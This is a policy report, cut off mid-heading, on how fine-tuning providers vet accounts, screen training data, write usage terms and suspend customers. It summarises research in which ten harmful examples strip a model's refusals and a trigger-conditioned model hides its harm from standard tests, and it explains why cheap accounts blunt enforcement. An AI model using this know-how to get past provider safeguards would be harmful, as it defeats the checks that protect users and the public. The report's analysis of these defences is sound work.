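# Account vetting, usage policies and enforcement against fine-tuning abuse

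## Hosted fine-tuning and the points where a provider can refuse a customer

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model. A company that wants a language model to sort its email or write in a house style collects examples of good answers and briefly trains the model on them. In hosted fine-tuning, the training runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Amazon. The customer sends data and can then use the modified model, but usually does not receive its weights, the numbers in the model that training adjusts.

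Providers train their models to refuse requests for malware, say, or for instructions on building weapons, but a customer can use hosted fine-tuning to remove those refusals or teach the model a harmful task. Providers have two kinds of control against this. Content controls examine the training data, the finished model and its answers. Customer controls deal with whoever is behind the account. They include checking who customers are and what they intend (account vetting), setting terms that customers must accept, trying to work out which accounts belong to one operator (account linking), and removing access temporarily or permanently (suspension). Much less is public about customer controls than about content controls, and most published cases of enforcement concern ordinary use of a model, not fine-tuning.

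### One job from start to finish

OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a fine-tuning job small enough to follow from start to finish. The customer wants a model that calls a weather tool whenever someone asks about a city's weather. The training file has ten examples, one per city, each pairing a question with the right response. OpenAI began withdrawing this service in May 2026, but other providers' services follow much the same steps.

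A provider can first refuse a customer at account sign-up, before any data arrives. It can then see only the information requested on the sign-up form, a means of payment and the network address of the connection. Thinking Machines Lab, a startup whose Tinker service fine-tunes models with publicly available weights, began with a private test and a waitlist, according to VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines' first official product is here*. It opened Tinker to general availability in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, customers must give accurate account information, answer for all activity on their accounts and report stolen passwords, but a provider has to run its own checks to confirm that customers comply.

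The customer next uploads the training data, and the provider can then read every example. Microsoft automatically screens the data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm before training starts. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer pays nothing, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. OpenAI has a similar check. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe for its newer models, although GPT-3.5 had accepted the same file and OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged nothing in it. If the report is accurate, the rejection was a false positive.

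The customer then orders the training run by naming a base model, a file and a training method. The record of OpenAI's weather job lists the customer's organization ID, the file, the settings, and start and finish times about 15 minutes apart. A provider can refuse the job or alter it, for instance by mixing examples of safe behavior into the customer's data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes this option for Google DeepMind. Some services give customers more access at this stage. Tinker lets them send test prompts to a model while it is still training, so a check made only after the run comes too late for those prompts.

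After training, the provider can test the model before the customer deploys it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories for this test, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category failed. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the new model and records only whether the model can be deployed. This helps protect customers' privacy but leaves investigators little to review later.

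The provider can examine a job more closely at this point because it has the training data, the original model and the tuned model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave all three to an auditing agent, a language model with tools that investigates a job and scores its risk from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight harmful models, whose training data had passed ordinary moderation, and five harmless ones. The best setup caught 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false positive rate of 1%. The false positive rate is based on only 100 audits of the harmless models, so it amounts to about one false alarm. With the threshold set to allow no false alarms, the same setup caught 6.2%.

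If the model passes, the provider keeps it on its own machines and the customer sends it requests. The steps in Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* also end with the tuned model on Google's own platform. The provider can then screen requests and answers, block an answer, switch the model off or suspend the account. How much its staff see depends on what it has promised about privacy. When customers deploy customized Nova models on Amazon SageMaker, automated classifiers look for violations and no person reviews the inputs or outputs, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*.

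Sources assign responsibility for the results of fine-tuning differently. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on technical defenses, makes the provider fully responsible for safety because it both trains and hosts the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which covers Amazon's main service for running AI models, makes customers responsible for the data they input and the content they generate. Both positions can hold, since the provider can be the one able to prevent harm even when the customer has agreed to take the blame.

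Hosting also means that a late refusal can still be effective, as long as the weights stay on the provider's servers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to weights that customers download and to modified versions of them. But once a model runs on someone else's machine, the provider cannot monitor it or turn it off, and has little beyond those terms to limit how it is used.

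### Why content checks do not settle the matter

Content controls are harder to build for fine-tuning than for ordinary use. Shah and colleagues point out that the range of possible attacks is much wider, and that even fine-tuning on data that looks harmless can remove a model's safeguards. Checking examples one at a time will miss a dataset whose examples are harmful only in combination.

A provider also can't tell from a dataset alone who wants the model or why. The same violent text might train a classifier that removes threats from a website, or a model that writes them. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on a Microsoft help forum, Ayala (2025) described a case where Microsoft had vetted an organization and approved it to change the content filters on models it deployed, but the check on training data did not take this into account. Ayala's organization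 had a training job fail because the data, which it needed for a classifier, contained violence.

In its sample refusal message, Microsoft tells the customer to "fix the data and try again." This helps an honest customer, but a failed check is also information about the customer, and the provider has to decide whether to keep a record of it. If the provider treats each refusal separately, someone with bad intentions can keep trying at no charge and learn each time which category failed.

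### Ten examples for less than twenty cents

The standard reason for concern is a paper from October 2023, soon after OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) paired each of ten harmful requests from a public dataset with an answer that complied, then submitted them as an ordinary fine-tuning job, which cost less than $0.20.

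They then gave the model 330 harmful instructions that were not in the training data, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited. GPT-4, a stronger model, graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after it. Using 100 training examples instead of ten raised the figure only to 91.8%. The model had learned a general willingness to comply from very few examples. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief, the same researchers interpret this as removing a guardrail over behavior that was already there.

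As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, the fine-tuning jobs set off none of OpenAI's checks. They told OpenAI before publishing and expected it to add defenses. They also tested some remedies. Mixing 100 safe examples into the 100 harmful ones cut the rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still far worse than the original model. Testing the finished model also had limits, because one of their models gave the worst grade of answer to only 4.2% of instructions in a standard test, but to 63.3% under a condition known only to whoever had trained it.

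This result is old and comes from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the grades measured whether an answer broke the rules, not how much damage it could do. Providers' checks have improved since, but the problem persisted with newer models. Two years later, Egler and colleagues built their eight harmful models through OpenAI's service, some of them from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and all eight got past the defenses then in place. OpenAI still requires only ten examples for a fine-tuning job.

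Many customer controls depend on scale, so the size of a fine-tuning job matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Nvidia's framework, under which the company screens the identity of "users with high output needs". A ten-example job would never trigger that kind of screening, although heavy use of the resulting model might. Shah and colleagues describe a related problem in banking. Once US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split their payments to stay below the threshold, and splitting itself became an offense. A fine-tuning customer who needs only ten examples would not have to split the job to stay below a size threshold.

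Raising the price is no better a deterrent. Harmful training can cost as little as twenty cents, so a fee high enough to deter it would have to be hundreds of times the cost of the training, and honest customers would have to pay it too. Account history doesn't solve the problem either, because the harmful job can be the first thing an account does, which leaves the provider no earlier behavior to compare it with. Training can also finish within minutes, before anyone has reviewed it. Suspending the account afterwards still cuts off access to a hosted model, but the customer keeps the answers already received.

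The effect of a ban also depends on how hard it is to open a new account. An abuser who needs only two minutes and an email address loses almost nothing, but one who must provide a passport or company registration, or wait a week, suffers a real loss even if the fine-tuning job was small.

### Six kinds of customer

The size of the loss depends on the customer. A careless customer can do harm without meaning to. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used and harmless dataset, the share of worst-grade answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. In *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer who had filtered every training prompt still got occasional violent or discriminatory output and worried about losing the account. A curious customer only wants to see whether the safeguards can be removed. Researchers test the same thing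 deliberately and report the results, and Qi and colleagues thanked OpenAI for a grant of research credits. A provider looking only at the training data may be unable to tell a researcher's job from a criminal's.

Criminals appear in the public record mostly as ordinary users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used several ChatGPT accounts to help develop malware; OpenAI banned the accounts. That case involved prompting, not fine-tuning, as did the cluster of accounts that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) connects to Rybar, a Russia-origin network that used ChatGPT to translate and write social media posts. State-backed customers differ from criminals chiefly in having more resources. They can pay for front companies, wait longer, and avoid relying on one supplier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*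 (2026) notes that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model, so a single provider may see only part of an operation.

A competitor wants to copy the model's abilities, usually through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This, too, is mostly a problem of ordinary model use rather than fine-tuning. Providers object to rivals distilling their models without permission, not to the technique itself, which OpenAI's fine-tuning guide recommends for teaching a smaller OpenAI model from a larger one. A competitor needs many outputs, so volume triggers that would miss a ten-example fine-tuning job have a fair chance of detecting distillation.

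Terms of use influence people who read them and have something to lose, but criminals will accept any terms. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that such policies list forbidden content and authorize penalties, from query limits to a ban. They can prompt a researcher to ask permission first or make an established competitor's lawyers hesitate, and they may deter some curious users.

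Identity verification, which uses official documents to match an account to a person or organization, should stop most people who are merely curious, since they have little reason to hand over a passport. It should also stop criminals who lack a convincing false identity or someone else's account. It does not stop careless customers, who are who they say they are, or states, which can supply genuine papers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes stricter checks for more dangerous content, with a commercial identity service for moderately risky content and professional certification for the riskiest. The paper acknowledges that this could be too restrictive, and unfair to people in countries where such credentials are hard to get.

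Reviewing the intended use requires more from the customer. Shah and colleagues suggest that customers submit a written statement of purpose, like the protocols that universities require for research with dangerous applications, and that staff test the dataset before the customer gets the model. This control is the most likely to distinguish a researcher from a criminal, and the staff test could also catch a careless customer's mistake. The review might expose a competitor that applies under its own name, but a well-prepared front company could pass. The work is also slow and expensive, which makes it difficult to combine with a service open to anyone with a credit card.

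Account linking works against operators who need many accounts or keep coming back, namely competitors, organized criminals and the less careful state-backed groups. It doesn't help when the harmful job is an operator's first, because there is no earlier activity to link it to. Suspension most affects customers who depend on their accounts, such as researchers and careless businesses, whom a provider has the least reason to punish. It delays criminals and states for a period that depends on what the next account costs.

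## From application review to self-serve fine-tuning, 2020 to 2024

OpenAI started with the slowest of these controls, asking customers what they planned to do. In June 2020 it released an API that let outside developers send requests to its GPT-3 models, which continued whatever text a user supplied. The API was in private beta, so developers had to request access. The form asked for little more than a description of the intended use, according to Flowrite, a startup that used GPT-3 to write emails and got in after five days. Tens of thousands of people had applied by late August, and OpenAI was still choosing whom to invite in October.

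Developers had to pass a stricter check, called a "production review", before launching a product. OpenAI (2020) asked whether it supported the proposed use, how risky and open-ended the product was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. Open-endedness counted heavily because a product that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt was especially easy to misuse. OpenAI therefore favored constraints such as having a person check the output, capping its length or limiting its topics.

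The review concerned products that ran on a model OpenAI had trained. The launch announcement mentioned that customers could train the model on their own examples, but none of OpenAI's published review questions dealt with training data.

OpenAI ended its API waitlist in November 2021. Developers in supported countries could then sign up and experiment immediately, but OpenAI still reviewed their applications before launch. OpenAI (2021) credited the change to better safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more closely. It also published nine categories of forbidden content, from hate to malware. The list included adult content because OpenAI's system could not yet reliably tell harmful from acceptable cases.

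### Fine-tuning with a single command

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI opened GPT-3 fine-tuning to every API customer. According to OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021), a customer ran one command with a training file and could use the model as soon as training ended. The customer did not have to explain the purpose of the data, and the announcement mentions no check of the file or the finished model. A customer who built a product with the model still had to submit it for production review, but one who only wanted the model's answers did not go through that review.

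In June 2021, OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* reported that fewer than 100 examples could shift a model's behavior toward chosen values, and that the method worked better on larger models. Qi and colleagues later used the same sensitivity to small datasets to make a model behave worse.

OpenAI dropped its production review in March 2023, when it opened its API to the model behind ChatGPT. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* mentions the removal in one line of a list of improvements for developers and attributes it to better automated monitoring. OpenAI didn't describe the monitoring or publish any test of it. The same list introduced a default 30-day limit on keeping customers' API data, which protects privacy but restricts how far back an investigator can look.

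At that point customers could fine-tune only the older GPT-3 models. Fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo followed in August 2023, again without an application, but this time OpenAI announced that it would screen each training file. It used its Moderation API, which classifies harmful text, and a second system that used GPT-4 to look for unsafe examples. These checks replaced the human reviewer and examined only the file, not the customer. OpenAI's sample job, three passes over 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), cost $2.40. Within two months of the launch, Qi and colleagues had published their attack on the service.

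OpenAI was more careful with GPT-4. It announced an experimental program for GPT-4 fine-tuning in *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (November 2023). Only developers already fine-tuning GPT-3.5 could apply, and OpenAI would invite them to do so as "quality and safety" improved. OpenAI did not say what information applicants would have to provide, but the restriction gave it a record of their earlier jobs to review before it let them train the stronger model. It also began building custom models with a few selected organizations.

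This caution lasted about nine months. On August 20, 2024, OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o, then its main model, to developers on every paid tier, who again needed only to pay and upload a file. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) describes two safeguards: continuous automated safety tests on tuned models and monitoring of how customers used them.

Training GPT-4o, the stronger model, on 25,000 tokens cost about 63 cents, compared with 20 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo at its launch price. Until late September 2024, training GPT-4o on that many tokens was free, because OpenAI gave every organization a million training tokens a day at no charge.

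### What usage tiers measure

The "paid tiers" in that announcement are OpenAI's usage tiers, levels that set how much a customer may use the API. OpenAI published them in November 2023 and moved customers up automatically. The forum thread *How to move up in Usage Tiers* reproduces an early version from OpenAI's documentation:

| Tier | Total paid | Time since first payment | Monthly usage limit |
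|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | none | $100 |
| 2 | $50 | 7 days | $500 |
| 3 | $100 | 7 days | $1,000 |
| 4 | $250 | 14 days | $5,000 |
| 5 | $1,000 | 30 days | $10,000 |

For a few weeks the tiers also controlled who could fine-tune. According to another forum post, *Customize GPT-4o Mini with Fine-Tuning*, OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o mini to tiers 4 and 5 first, on July 23, 2024, so a new customer had to spend $250 and wait two weeks. By August 20 every paid tier had access, and a new customer had to spend only $5, with no wait.

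A tier shows that someone has paid. In the early version, it also showed that some time had passed since the first payment. The waiting periods help somewhat against fraud by giving the owner of a stolen card time to notice and dispute the charge. They also slow down anyone who has to keep opening new accounts. But the amount someone spends doesn't show what they intend to do. A criminal could reach tier 4 with $250 and a two-week wait, while a graduate student running small safety experiments might never have got there. Tiers can even favor some abusers, because a competitor collecting huge numbers of outputs for distillation gets higher limits by buying more.

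OpenAI has since dropped the waiting periods. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, as it stood in November 2026, lists three paid tiers, Build, Launch and Grow, which customers reach with total purchases of $5, $100 and $500. Grow allows up to $200,000 of use a month, 20 times the old tier 5 limit for half the qualifying payment. The tiers limit volume, and OpenAI now warns that reaching one does not guarantee access to every model. Some models may have separate requirements.

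### Microsoft's registration form

Microsoft sold access to the same models through its cloud and kept human approval for longer. It launched Azure OpenAI Service by invitation only in November 2021, according to Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*. In May 2022 it began taking applications. Applicants had to show well-defined uses and follow the company's principles for responsible AI, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service helps customers accelerate innovation with large AI models*, and many met the standard by having people check the output before publishing it. When the service became generally available in January 2023, developers still had to apply and describe their intended use.

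Microsoft still required an application form for its Azure OpenAI Service in July 2024, more than a year after OpenAI had dropped its production review. Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* restricted access to approved enterprise customers and partners. They had to declare every planned use and submit another form to add one, and Microsoft could ask them to verify their information again. Customers who wanted to loosen the content filters or abuse monitoring had to meet further conditions and have a Microsoft account team.

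Fine-tuning was part of the Azure OpenAI service, so registration covered it. A Chinese tutorial on fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo in Azure, Alibaba Cloud's *Azure Machine Learning*, lists approved access to Azure OpenAI as a prerequisite. If a customer trained a model on text that another Azure model had generated, Microsoft also limited the tuned model to the uses that the registration form permitted.

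However, there is no sign that staff reviewed individual jobs. AliciaFrame (2023) announced the public preview of GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning in *Fine Tuning*, a post on Microsoft's blog that October, and described a process of a few commands with no second application. One reader asked in the comments when Azure OpenAI would open to all developers. An approved company could upload any data that passed automated checks, even if the data had little to do with the use the company had declared.

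Microsoft also moved slowly with stronger models, keeping GPT-4 fine-tuning in private preview for six months before opening it in May 2024. *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (AliciaFrame, 2024) presented the automated checks of training data and finished models as extra steps for this launch, partly to stop people from deliberately adapting the model for harm. GPT-4o fine-tuning reached all Azure OpenAI customers on August 28, 2024 (AliciaFrame, 2024, *Fine Tune GPT-4o on Azure OpenAI Service*).

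Eight days earlier, OpenAI had opened fine-tuning of the same model, GPT-4o, to anyone who had paid $5. A customer Microsoft turned away could go to OpenAI if they lived in a supported country. Microsoft's vetting protected its own service but could do little to keep a determined abuser from fine-tuning GPT-4o.

By June 2026, Microsoft had narrowed its registration requirement to certain restricted models and to customers who wanted to turn off safeguards. Anyone else with an Azure account could use most models without stating a purpose.

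### Opening access and structured access

OpenAI's early policy is an example of structured access, in which a developer keeps a model's weights and lets others use it under conditions the developer controls. When OpenAI explained in 2020 why it was not releasing GPT-3's weights, the first reason it gave was that selling access would pay for its research. It also wanted to limit misuse. It had worried that people would use its earlier model GPT-2 for disinformation, which is hard to prevent once a model is public. Nobody could predict every use of GPT-3, so OpenAI thought it safer to start with few customers, learn from them and widen access gradually. It could then cut off any use that turned out to be harmful.

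The argument for opening the API further relied partly on the benefits of wider access. OpenAI pointed out in 2020 that large models were too expensive for most small companies to run, so a hosted service could reach people whom published weights would not. By 2023 it argued that the best way to spread the gains from AI was "to allow everyone to build with it". Vetting limited these benefits. By September 2020, OpenAI's program for academic researchers had tens of thousands of applicants and had admitted very few, with priority for work on fairness and representation.

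Scale was another reason. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* reported that, nine months after launch, GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day for more than 300 applications. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through 120,000 words, so reading all the output would have taken about 37,500 people. Only software could monitor that much text. Reviewing the applications was a much smaller job, since 300 in nine months is about one a day, though OpenAI must also have reviewed some that never launched.

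The scale of fine-tuning explains why OpenAI automated its review of data better than it explains why the company stopped reviewing customers. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reported that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since August 2023. That is at least 800 models a day, which makes a strong case for automating the check on each file. But thousands of organizations over seven months is at most a few dozen new ones a day. OpenAI could probably have asked each of them once who they were and what they wanted to use fine-tuning for, even if an application process would also have drawn people who never trained a model.

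Demand was as large as OpenAI expected, but automated checks worked less well for fine-tuning than the company had expected. OpenAI had removed the production review because it had become better at monitoring ordinary use, and it then relied on similar tools for fine-tuning, which was a harder problem. Researchers got past those tools in 2023 and again in 2025.

The case for structured access has held up in one respect, since providers can withdraw hosted access. OpenAI scheduled the original GPT-3 models for shutdown in January 2024, and in May 2026 it closed its fine-tuning platform to new users. But the 2020 argument also rested on the assumptions that the provider would notice harmful use and that the model would keep behaving roughly as the provider had trained it, the second of which fine-tuning undermines.

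It is harder to judge whether human review would have done better. An applicant can lie about the intended use, and a reviewer who approves an honest company can't know what an employee will upload next year. For more than a year, Microsoft and OpenAI both offered fine-tuning of some of the same models but only one required registration, which is close to a natural experiment. However, neither company's announcements from those years give the number of applicants it refused or fine-tuning customers it caught, so they don't allow a comparison.

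## What customers agree to when they fine-tune, 2023 to 2026

Providers came to rely more on written rules as they stopped asking customers what they planned to do. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) dates this change more exactly than the company's announcements do. In October 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval of their applications. In November, about four months before it announced the end of its production review, it stopped requiring developers to register applications at all. It said it would instead monitor for violations with automated and manual methods. In February 2023, it merged its rules on content and on uses into one usage policy.

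A usage policy is part of a contract that a customer accepts by clicking a button or by using the service. The policy gives the provider grounds to reject a fine-tuning job, inspect the data, suspend the account or sue, but a classifier or an employee still has to detect the violation and apply the rule.

OpenAI rejected the fine-tuning job discussed in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, telling the customer that the file had "too many examples" that violated OpenAI's usage policies, or that it attempted to create outputs that would. "Too many" suggests that OpenAI tolerates some violating examples, but the policy gives no threshold. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reran a job that had passed OpenAI's safety tests, using the same data and settings, and the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released a fix. What customers may train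 therefore depends partly on tests they can't see, and these tests can change while the written rules stay the same.

Suing is the least likely of these steps to deter a small abuser. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, its contract with businesses and developers, sends most disputes to arbitration but lets either side ask a court to stop abuse of the service. It caps each side's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which is twenty cents for a customer who has only run a twenty-cent job. The cap does not apply to willful misconduct, which would probably include deliberately removing a model's safeguards, or to the customer's duty to cover OpenAI's costs when someone else sues over the customer's content. Even without the cap, OpenAI could collect only if it found the customer and the customer could pay.

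US and European law did little to make companies use these powers. Stanford CRFM noted in April 2024 that the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of usage policies but no enforcement of them, and the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House did not require enforcement either. China's interim rules did require providers to act against illegal use, with measures such as warnings and suspensions.

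### OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab on six points

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab publish detailed terms. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, so its terms now matter mainly to existing fine-tuning customers. The last column of the table shows which clauses are specific to customization and which are general rules that also cover it.

| Point | OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab (Tinker) | Specific to fine-tuning? |
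|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful training data | General bans on harmful uses and on circumventing safeguards apply | Customers answer for their datasets and may not upload unlawful, threatening or obscene material | Only Thinking Machines Lab's clause on datasets |
| Responsibility for the tuned model | Customers answer for their inputs and for all use of outputs | The company accepts no liability for creating tuned models; customers cover claims that arise from fine-tuning | Only Thinking Machines Lab's clauses |
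| Rival models | No use of models or outputs to help train substitutes | No development of competing products, and no benchmarking | Only OpenAI's exception for tuning its own models |
| Sale of keys | Banned | Banned without written consent | No |
| Right to monitor | OpenAI may use customer content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse | The company may review use and content but has no duty to | No |
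| Notice before suspension | Reasonable efforts, with exceptions | Reasonable efforts, but another clause allows suspension without notice | No |

OpenAI's usage policy does not mention fine-tuning by name, and its *Service terms* (2026) refer only to "fine-tuning files", in a clause about intellectual property. In that clause, OpenAI promises to cover API customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's rights, unless the customer had no right to use the files.

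Everything else depends on general rules. Training a model to stop refusing is a fairly clear case of "circumventing our safeguards", which OpenAI's usage policy forbids. Careless training is harder to classify. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. "Circumventing" suggests intent, but OpenAI does not define it, so a careless customer can't be sure they haven't broken the rule.

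When investigating abuse, OpenAI can look further back at training data than at ordinary requests, provided the customer hasn't deleted the files. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that OpenAI keeps fine-tuning files until the customer deletes them, but keeps API inputs and outputs for no more than 30 days by default. Under the *Services Agreement*, OpenAI may also keep abusive content after it closes an account and share information about it when reasonably necessary to protect others.

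The bans on selling keys matter because most customer controls are attached to an account. If a customer passes a check and then sells the key, the buyer gets access without being checked. OpenAI also forbids customers to resell access to their accounts, and selling prepaid credits can lead to immediate suspension under its *Service credit terms*. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for any business that gives other people direct access to its models. An application that only uses a model for one of its features does not need this approval.

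### Cloud platforms and layers of terms

Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell access to other companies' models, so their customers can face several sets of rules at once. Microsoft's general Product Terms forbid customers to resell Azure services and hold them responsible for what outsiders do with those services through the customers' own products. Customers must also follow a code of conduct for AI services, which Microsoft says replaced separate codes for generative AI, face recognition and synthetic speech. SAMexpert (2026), a licensing consultancy, reports that in June 2026 Microsoft extended the code to every model deployed through Foundry, its AI platform. SAMexpert adds that this was Microsoft's third monthly rewrite of the AI terms in a row, and that Microsoft did not announce all the changes.

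The companies that make the models may add their own conditions. For Meta's Llama models, Microsoft lists a rule that customers with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. Customers must also indemnify Meta against certain claims. Customers who fine-tune the model must follow these general rules as well as Microsoft's own.

Microsoft says in its product documentation that its systems and staff analyze requests and answers for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a breach of the code or other terms, except where it has approved changes for a customer. Only the automated screening of training data, described earlier, is specific to fine-tuning. AWS, by contrast, monitors customized Nova models without human involvement.

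Amazon Bedrock also had layered terms in 2024. According to Stanford CRFM, customers had to accept a separate license for each model, which often referred to the developer's own usage policy. AWS's terms leave responsibility with the customer. Google had a standalone policy covering all its foundation models, but also thousands of other terms of service across its products. Stanford CRFM doubted that cloud companies would always have the expertise to enforce a developer's stricter rules, and it was often unclear whether they were obliged to.

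In 2024 the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and others explicitly banned political campaigning, but Google's did not. A campaign that trained a model on its fundraising emails could therefore have broken one provider's rules but not another's.

### The Thinking Machines Lab terms of January 2026

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* deal with fine-tuning more directly because it is the service's main purpose. Customers promise that their fine-tuning will follow the law and that they will not develop a model that violates the law or other people's rights. They also agree to cover, without a cap, the company's losses from claims arising from their datasets or fine-tuning. The company limits most of its own liability to the greater of $100 or the customer's fees for the previous 12 months.

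Thinking Machines Lab reserves "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor use of the service and customers' content, by automated or manual review. This lets it open a suspicious dataset without first asking the customer. Companies commonly reserve a right to monitor in such contracts without accepting a duty to do so, probably because a company that promised to monitor could face legal claims for doing it badly. As a result, nobody outside the company can count on any review taking place.

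Thinking Machines Lab promises to protect customers' confidential datasets and not to train its own models on their content. But under its *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* (2026), the company may train on everything that customers of its free service submit and can end their access without notice. The free service covers only ordinary use of the company's models, and customers may not fine-tune them or obtain their weights.

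Customers of the fine-tuning service may not hide their identity, impersonate others or misrepresent whom they work for. They also need written consent each time they buy, sell or transfer a key. These rules are general, but they may be the most useful ones against fine-tuning abuse, because it is easier to prove that someone gave a false name than to prove that a dataset of ordinary-looking examples had a harmful purpose. The terms do not mention checking identity documents, so the company would have to discover a false identity before it could act on it.

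One clause in Thinking Machines Lab's terms lets it suspend a customer's access immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could harm its systems or other customers, could expose someone to liability, breaks the rules or could be fraudulent. It must then make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. However, a separate clause lets it suspend or terminate access at any time, at its sole discretion and without notice.

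A customer who loses access for breaking the rules may also lose the trained model. When an account closes for other reasons, the company tries to keep the customer's data and stored weights available to download for 30 days, but it doesn't promise this when it terminates an account for a breach. Losing the model could seriously hurt a business that paid for months of training, but not an abuser who downloaded the weights as soon as training ended.

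### After the customer downloads the weights

The *Model Acceptable Use Policy* of July 2026 covers this situation for models that Thinking Machines Lab releases itself. Models from other companies come with their makers' licenses, to which the lab is not a party. Anyone who accesses, downloads or uses the weights of the lab's own models, or any modified version of them, agrees to the policy by doing so. On paper, this binds someone who has never had an account and receives a fine-tuned copy from a friend. A business that builds a product on one of these models is also responsible for its users' compliance. If the policy conflicts with the January terms over the use of these weights, the policy prevails, even on Tinker.

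Its list of banned uses is far more specific than the January one and includes weapons capable of mass casualties, attacks on power grids and sexual content involving minors. The policy also covers removing safeguards, but ambiguously. Thinking Machines Lab forbids users to disable protective measures "to engage in conduct or generate or manipulate content" that the policy prohibits. This could mean that removing refusals is itself a breach, or that it is a breach only when the purpose is a prohibited use. Under the second reading, a researcher who removes refusals to study the result has not breached the policy.

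The policy has no clauses on monitoring or suspension, which would be of little use once people run the model locally. The company could still sue violators if it could identify them. Stanford CRFM called strict enforcement nearly impossible for locally run models, and noted in 2024 that the legality of enforcing use restrictions in a family of similar licenses was still untested. These terms may restrain a company with a legal department, but they pose little risk to someone who redistributes a harmful model anonymously.

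### The rule against building rival models

Providers have rules against distillation by competitors. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) banned customers from using its models' outputs to develop AI models that compete with its own. Customers could still train models that sort or classify data, as long as they did not distribute or sell them, and they could fine-tune OpenAI's own models. This rule reportedly led OpenAI to suspend the account of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. OpenAI kept the rule in its May 2025 agreement.

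The rule mostly governs ordinary use, since it concerns what customers do with a model's answers, but the second exception is written for fine-tuning. It lets customers follow OpenAI's advice to train a smaller OpenAI model on a larger one's answers. If they used the same answers to train a substitute for OpenAI's model on Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's service, they would break OpenAI's rule. They might also break Thinking Machines Lab's terms, which forbid customers to use the service in ways that violate other companies' terms.

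OpenAI expanded on the rule in November 2026. Customers may not use its models or their outputs to create, choose or provide training data or feedback for a model intended as a substitute for one of OpenAI's own. The ban covers scoring such a model's answers, filtering its training data and building the tasks it practices on. It also applies to people who never train the model themselves, such as a contractor who prepares the data. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) calls this a clarification of existing restrictions and adds that express permissions in customers' agreements still apply. But the earlier wording concerned using outputs to "develop" competing models, so a contractor who only filtered data might well have thought this was allowed.

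OpenAI justifies the rule on safety grounds, saying that training on its models' outputs can transfer their abilities without their safeguards. Stanford CRFM says developers use such rules to stop others from building competitors with their products, and that this concentrates the market for models trained on model outputs. Both explanations are plausible, but the rule's wording fits the commercial one better. It covers a safe, well-tested rival but not a dangerous model that nobody intended as a substitute for OpenAI's. OpenAI would have to deal with the dangerous model under its general rules against harmful use.

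Thinking Machines Lab's version is broader in some ways. Customers may not use the service to develop competing products, for benchmarking, or in any other way that is to the company's "detriment or disadvantage". OpenAI expressly permits benchmarking. A researcher publishing a comparison of fine-tuning services would need to be careful with Thinking Machines Lab's terms.

### Less protection before suspension

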